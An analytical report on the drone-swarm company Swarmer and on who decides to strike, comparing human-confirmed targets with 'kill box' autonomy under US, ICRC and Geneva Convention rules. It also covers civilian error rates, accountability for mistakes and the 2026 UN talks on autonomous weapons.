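Swarmer warns in its prospectus that peace in Ukraine could weaken its data advantage. Its drones would stop producing new combat records, and the existing records would lose value as armies changed their jammers, camouflage and aircraft. Competitors would lose the same source of new data, so Swarmer might keep whatever lead it had when the fighting stopped. But competitors would have time to catch up using shared archives and test ranges, and peacetime customers could ask for the controlled comparisons that Swarmer has not yet published.

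## Who decides to strike

Under Swarmer's stated policy, people keep authority over lethal force and its AI makes no decision a person has not authorised in advance. A soldier could satisfy this policy by looking at a picture of one lorry and approving an attack on it, or by drawing a box on a map and approving attacks on any enemy vehicle inside it. In the second case, the drones would choose what to destroy.

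### What counts as human control

A human is in the loop if a person must give approval before a weapon uses force. A supervised weapon, often described as having a human "on the loop", can attack without approval, but a person watches it and can stop it. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention, so a supervised weapon can also be autonomous.

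US policy treats it that way. The current version of the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, which took effect in 2023, defines an autonomous weapon as one that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", even if an operator can override it (DefenseScoop, 2023). Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, quoted this definition as current in July 2026. He roughly equates "in the loop" with the Pentagon's semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" with its operator-supervised ones. The definition has barely changed since 2012. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the department had dropped the word "human" before "operator", but this changes little because the directive defines an operator as a person.

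The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) uses a similar definition. Its 2021 position defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. A person activates the weapon, and it strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a general description of a target. That person does not choose the specific target or know exactly when and where the strike will happen. A landmine is a crude autonomous weapon by this definition, since the soldier who lays it cannot know who will step on it.

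Neither definition depends on how advanced the software is. The Washington think tank CNAS (2021) lists the parts of an attack that a machine can handle, which are finding, tracking and identifying possible targets, pointing them out to an operator, ranking the selected ones, timing the shot and steering the weapon to its target. A weapon can do all of this and still be semi-autonomous under the US directive, as long as an operator has selected the target or a specific group of targets.

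### Who decides what in the trench mission

In Swarmer's usual mission, one reconnaissance drone and two bombers attack a Russian trench. The table assigns the main decisions under two possible arrangements.

| Decision | If a person confirms the target after the drones find it | If the order to attack comes beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Where to search | Person | Person |
| What kind of target to attack | Person | Person |
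| Whether this is such a target | Software suggests, person checks | Software |
| Whether to attack this one | Person | Software |
| Which bomber attacks | Software | Software |
| When to release the bombs | Software | Software |

The software chooses which drone drops the bomb and when, but this does not affect the classification. A mission has a human in the loop when a person confirms the strike. If the order covers any enemy position the drones may find, they are operating as an autonomous weapon, even if a person is watching and could call them back.

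The *Wall Street Journal* report in To Vima is consistent with either arrangement. The Ukrainian officer described "the command to engage when it is spotted", which sounds like an order given before anyone has seen the target. Swarmer told the same reporters that a human ultimately decides whether to pull the trigger. The company may count the order as pulling the trigger, or the officer may have left out a step where the operator checks the video.

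Alternatively, the crew may already know about the trench from earlier flights and send the drones to find its exact position. A person would then have selected the target, even though the order came before the drones located it, and the mission would probably count as semi-autonomous under the US definition.

Interviews with Swarmer's founders do not fully establish who decides to strike. According to the early Mind.ua profile, the software suggests how best to reach and hit a target, and a human makes the final decision to strike. In 2026, Fink likewise told AFP that people choose the targets or take over the drones for the attack.

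While he was chief executive, Kupriienko described a wider range of uses to The Air Current, an aviation news service. In one, the operator picks targets on a video screen. In the other, an operator confident that an area contains no civilians or friendly troops marks it on a map as a "kill box", and the drones select targets inside it themselves. Both the Pentagon and the ICRC would call drones used this way autonomous weapons.

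That interview shows that Swarmer's then chief executive considered kill-box missions an acceptable use, and the company's policy also allows them. The interview covers how an operator might use the product and does not show that any crew has flown such a mission. Swarmer probably designed the software for both arrangements, with crews and their commanders deciding which to use. How often they let the drones choose is not public.

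### When things change after the order

Jamming might cut the drones off a minute after the operator gives the order. If the operator had confirmed a particular trench, the bombers would be carrying out a person's decision, much like a shell in flight. If the order covered anything hostile in the zone, the drones would still have to select a target, and nobody could stop them.

An earlier version of the Department of Defense's directive required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned craft to be designed so that, if communications failed, they would attack only targets an authorised operator had already selected. Swarmer could apply the same rule by having drones without a confirmed target fly home when they lose contact. The "big red button" in Swarmer's first version is no substitute, because its signal cannot reach a drone that is out of contact. But under this rule Russia could use a jammer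 to turn back every drone without a confirmed target, and customers buy the software partly to keep drones useful under jamming.

A civilian or a surrendering soldier may also enter the zone. The laws of war require attackers to call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, and they protect soldiers who clearly surrender. Russian soldiers have surrendered to drones by gesturing at the camera, which a pilot watching the video can understand. Software can recognize the gesture only if its developers have trained it to. A model trained only to find soldiers might assign a higher confidence score to a man standing in the open with his hands up than to one hiding in a dugout.

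Confirming the target does not fully solve this problem, because the soldier may surrender before the bombers arrive. The operator therefore has to keep watching after approving the strike and be able to cancel it, both of which depend on the radio link.

An approval also becomes less reliable with time. According to Mind.ua, Swarmer's first version could operate up to an hour's flight away. A person can walk four or five kilometres in an hour, so a kill box that was empty when the operator drew it may have people in it when the drones arrive. An expiry time on each order or a smaller box would help.

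The ICRC recommends such limits on the duration and area of an autonomous weapon's use. It also wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, which would rule out a kill box over an occupied trench even if no civilians lived nearby. The earlier US directive had a narrower restriction, letting supervised autonomous weapons defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks but not select humans as targets.

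### The case for letting software choose

Kupriienko's main argument for the software is Ukraine's shortage of soldiers. But the software reduces crew sizes mostly because operators no longer steer each drone by hand. An operator who isn't flying three drones has time to look at a picture of a trench and approve the attack. The shortage is therefore a good reason to let software fly the drones and choose which one drops the bomb, but a much weaker reason to let it choose the target.

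Drone teams work within range of Russian drones and artillery, so smaller crews also put fewer people in danger. The overall effect on soldiers' safety depends on where the army sends the six people no longer needed for each mission.

Jamming is the best argument for letting drones decide whether to strike. If the enemy cuts the video link, nobody can confirm a target, and an army that requires confirmation may have to abandon the attack. The *Journal* notes that drones close to one another are harder to cut off, but this protects their coordination more than the operator's video feed.

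If the target is fixed, such as a trench, the operator can confirm it from an earlier image, and the drones can then find and attack it without further contact. Swarmer told The Air Current that it uses other companies' automated terminal guidance, which steers a drone over the last stretch to its target. The operator cannot confirm a vehicle in advance if it first appears inside the jammed area, so the army has to choose between losing the target and letting the software decide whether to strike.

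### The case against

Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warns that without decisive action by states, civilians would be "dangerously exposed to rapidly advancing military technologies". The software could, for example, mistake civilians for soldiers. How often it attacks the wrong target depends on who is in the area and on the model's quality.

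In a hypothetical example, the software correctly flags 95 per cent of military vehicles and wrongly flags 2 per cent of civilian ones. In a zone with 10 military and 20 civilian vehicles, it would flag about 9.5 military vehicles and 0.4 civilian ones, so about 4 per cent of its targets would be civilian. With 200 civilian vehicles, it would flag four of them, and about 30 per cent of its targets would be civilian. The same software could therefore be tolerable on an empty stretch of front but disastrous near a town. This supports Kupriienko's condition that a kill box contain no civilians, but that condition protects civilians only if the operator is right that none are present. Swarmer has published no error rates, so the calculation cannot be done with real numbers.

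Defenders of such systems can reply that people make these mistakes too. Kupriienko told The Air Current that telling friend from foe is a "core problem" of any military engagement, with or without drones. Even *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), a former US Army Ranger's case for human judgment, acknowledges human error in its title. The essay opens twenty hours into a firefight in Afghanistan in 2009, when nobody would expect perfect judgment.

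It makes sense to compare software with tired soldiers rather than ideal ones, because people make mistakes. But three drones with the same model will tend to make the same error, whereas three pilots looking at the same lorry may disagree, and one of them may object. If the two bombers rely on the reconnaissance drone's identification, a single mistake sends both to the wrong place.

Critics also worry that human approval will become a formality. ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) urges states to preserve "meaningful human control", a phrase meant to exclude a person who approves whatever appears on the screen. With three drones and one trench, the operator should have time to think. If 25 drones each found a target within the same ten minutes, a single operator would have 24 seconds for each target. With 100 drones, the operator would have six seconds, and would probably start approving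 by habit under that kind of pressure. More operators would allow more time for each target, but would use some of the personnel the software is supposed to save.

Kupriienko accepted that soldiers have valid concerns about trusting the technology, but said Swarmer built it to be clear, so that an operator understands "what's happening right now and what will happen next". This should make a malfunction easier to notice, but an operator can understand that a drone is about to bomb a lorry without knowing whose lorry it is.

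### Who answers for a mistake

If Swarmer's drones bombed a farmer's lorry, the mistake could have several causes. Swarmer's model might have misclassified the lorry, or the drone maker's camera might have been too poor to distinguish it from a military vehicle. Another supplier's navigation system might have put the drone outside the approved zone. The army might have trained the crew badly, the operator might have drawn the zone too wide, or the commander might have relied on old intelligence.

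Swarmer shares some of the work with the drone makers. It told The Air Current that it builds the AI for each type of drone around that aircraft's abilities and limits, which takes a few weeks to a few months. A fault may therefore come from how the software and the aircraft interact, even if each works as intended. Swarmer's main customer could also sublicense the software, so Swarmer may not have dealt directly with the unit that flew the mission.

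Under international law, Ukraine is responsible for violations by its armed forces, whichever component failed. Punishing an individual is harder because war crimes generally require intent or knowledge, and an operator who believed that a zone was empty may have had neither. A programmer who wrote the classifier a year earlier is even further from the decision to strike. Victims could try to sue the companies, but they would have to show which product failed, using records that the companies and the army control.

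Under the Pentagon's rules, people who authorise, direct or operate weapons with autonomous functions must take appropriate care and follow the law of war, according to *Guidance DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a summary from the technology reseller Carahsoft. The weapon must also have performed reliably under realistic conditions. Requiring both is sensible, because a crew cannot take proper care with software whose failures nobody has measured. Swarmer's limited testing at full scale would be a problem for large groups of drones, but less so for groups of three.

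Having a person confirm each target makes blame easier to trace. If the software records the image, the time and the name of the person who approved the strike, investigators can ask whether that person should have seen the mistake. With a kill-box order, they can identify only the person who chose the area. That person may be at fault for drawing the box around a village, but not for failing to recognise a lorry that only the drones saw.

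### The UN talks and the rules that bind Ukraine

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, and the latest attempt to start negotiating one failed in November 2026. The member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particularly harmful arms, met in Geneva for a week. Farge (2026) reports in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* that they ended the meeting on 21 November with a promise to develop new rules within two years, but left open whether the rules would be legally binding.

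About 100 countries wanted binding rules. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 halfway through the conference, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The United States, Russia and Israel were opposed. The convention has 128 parties and takes decisions by consensus, so a majority was not enough. Russia's objections to the rules of procedure also forced some formal meetings to be cancelled.

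According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted negotiations to begin in 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the glass could be half full or half empty. Farge reports that some observers and former officers want states to consider negotiating outside the convention, where no single country could block a treaty and those opposed could decline to join.

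American rules matter to Swarmer because it wants to sell to the Pentagon. The *Journal* reported in 2025 that the current rules of engagement of the United States and its allies require a person in the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. Rules of engagement are orders for particular forces and operations, and governments can change them. Directive 3000.09 allows autonomous weapons but requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". Many of these weapons must also pass a review by senior officials, who can waive it in urgent cases. Human Rights Watch has urged the Pentagon to limit the waivers and make the reviews transparent.

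The directive does not bind Ukraine's forces. Ukraine is a party to the Geneva Conventions and their first Additional Protocol, which requires armies to distinguish civilians from fighters, take precautions and avoid civilian harm that is excessive for the military gain. These duties apply to attacks with Swarmer's software as to any other attack, but they do not expressly require a person to confirm each target. The protocol also requires Ukraine to check whether any new weapon it adopts would break international law, but not to publish the result.

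Ukraine joined the International Criminal Court on 1 January 2025 but declared that for seven years it would not accept the court's jurisdiction over war crimes allegedly committed by its nationals. A case over a mistaken strike would therefore most likely go to Ukrainian courts.
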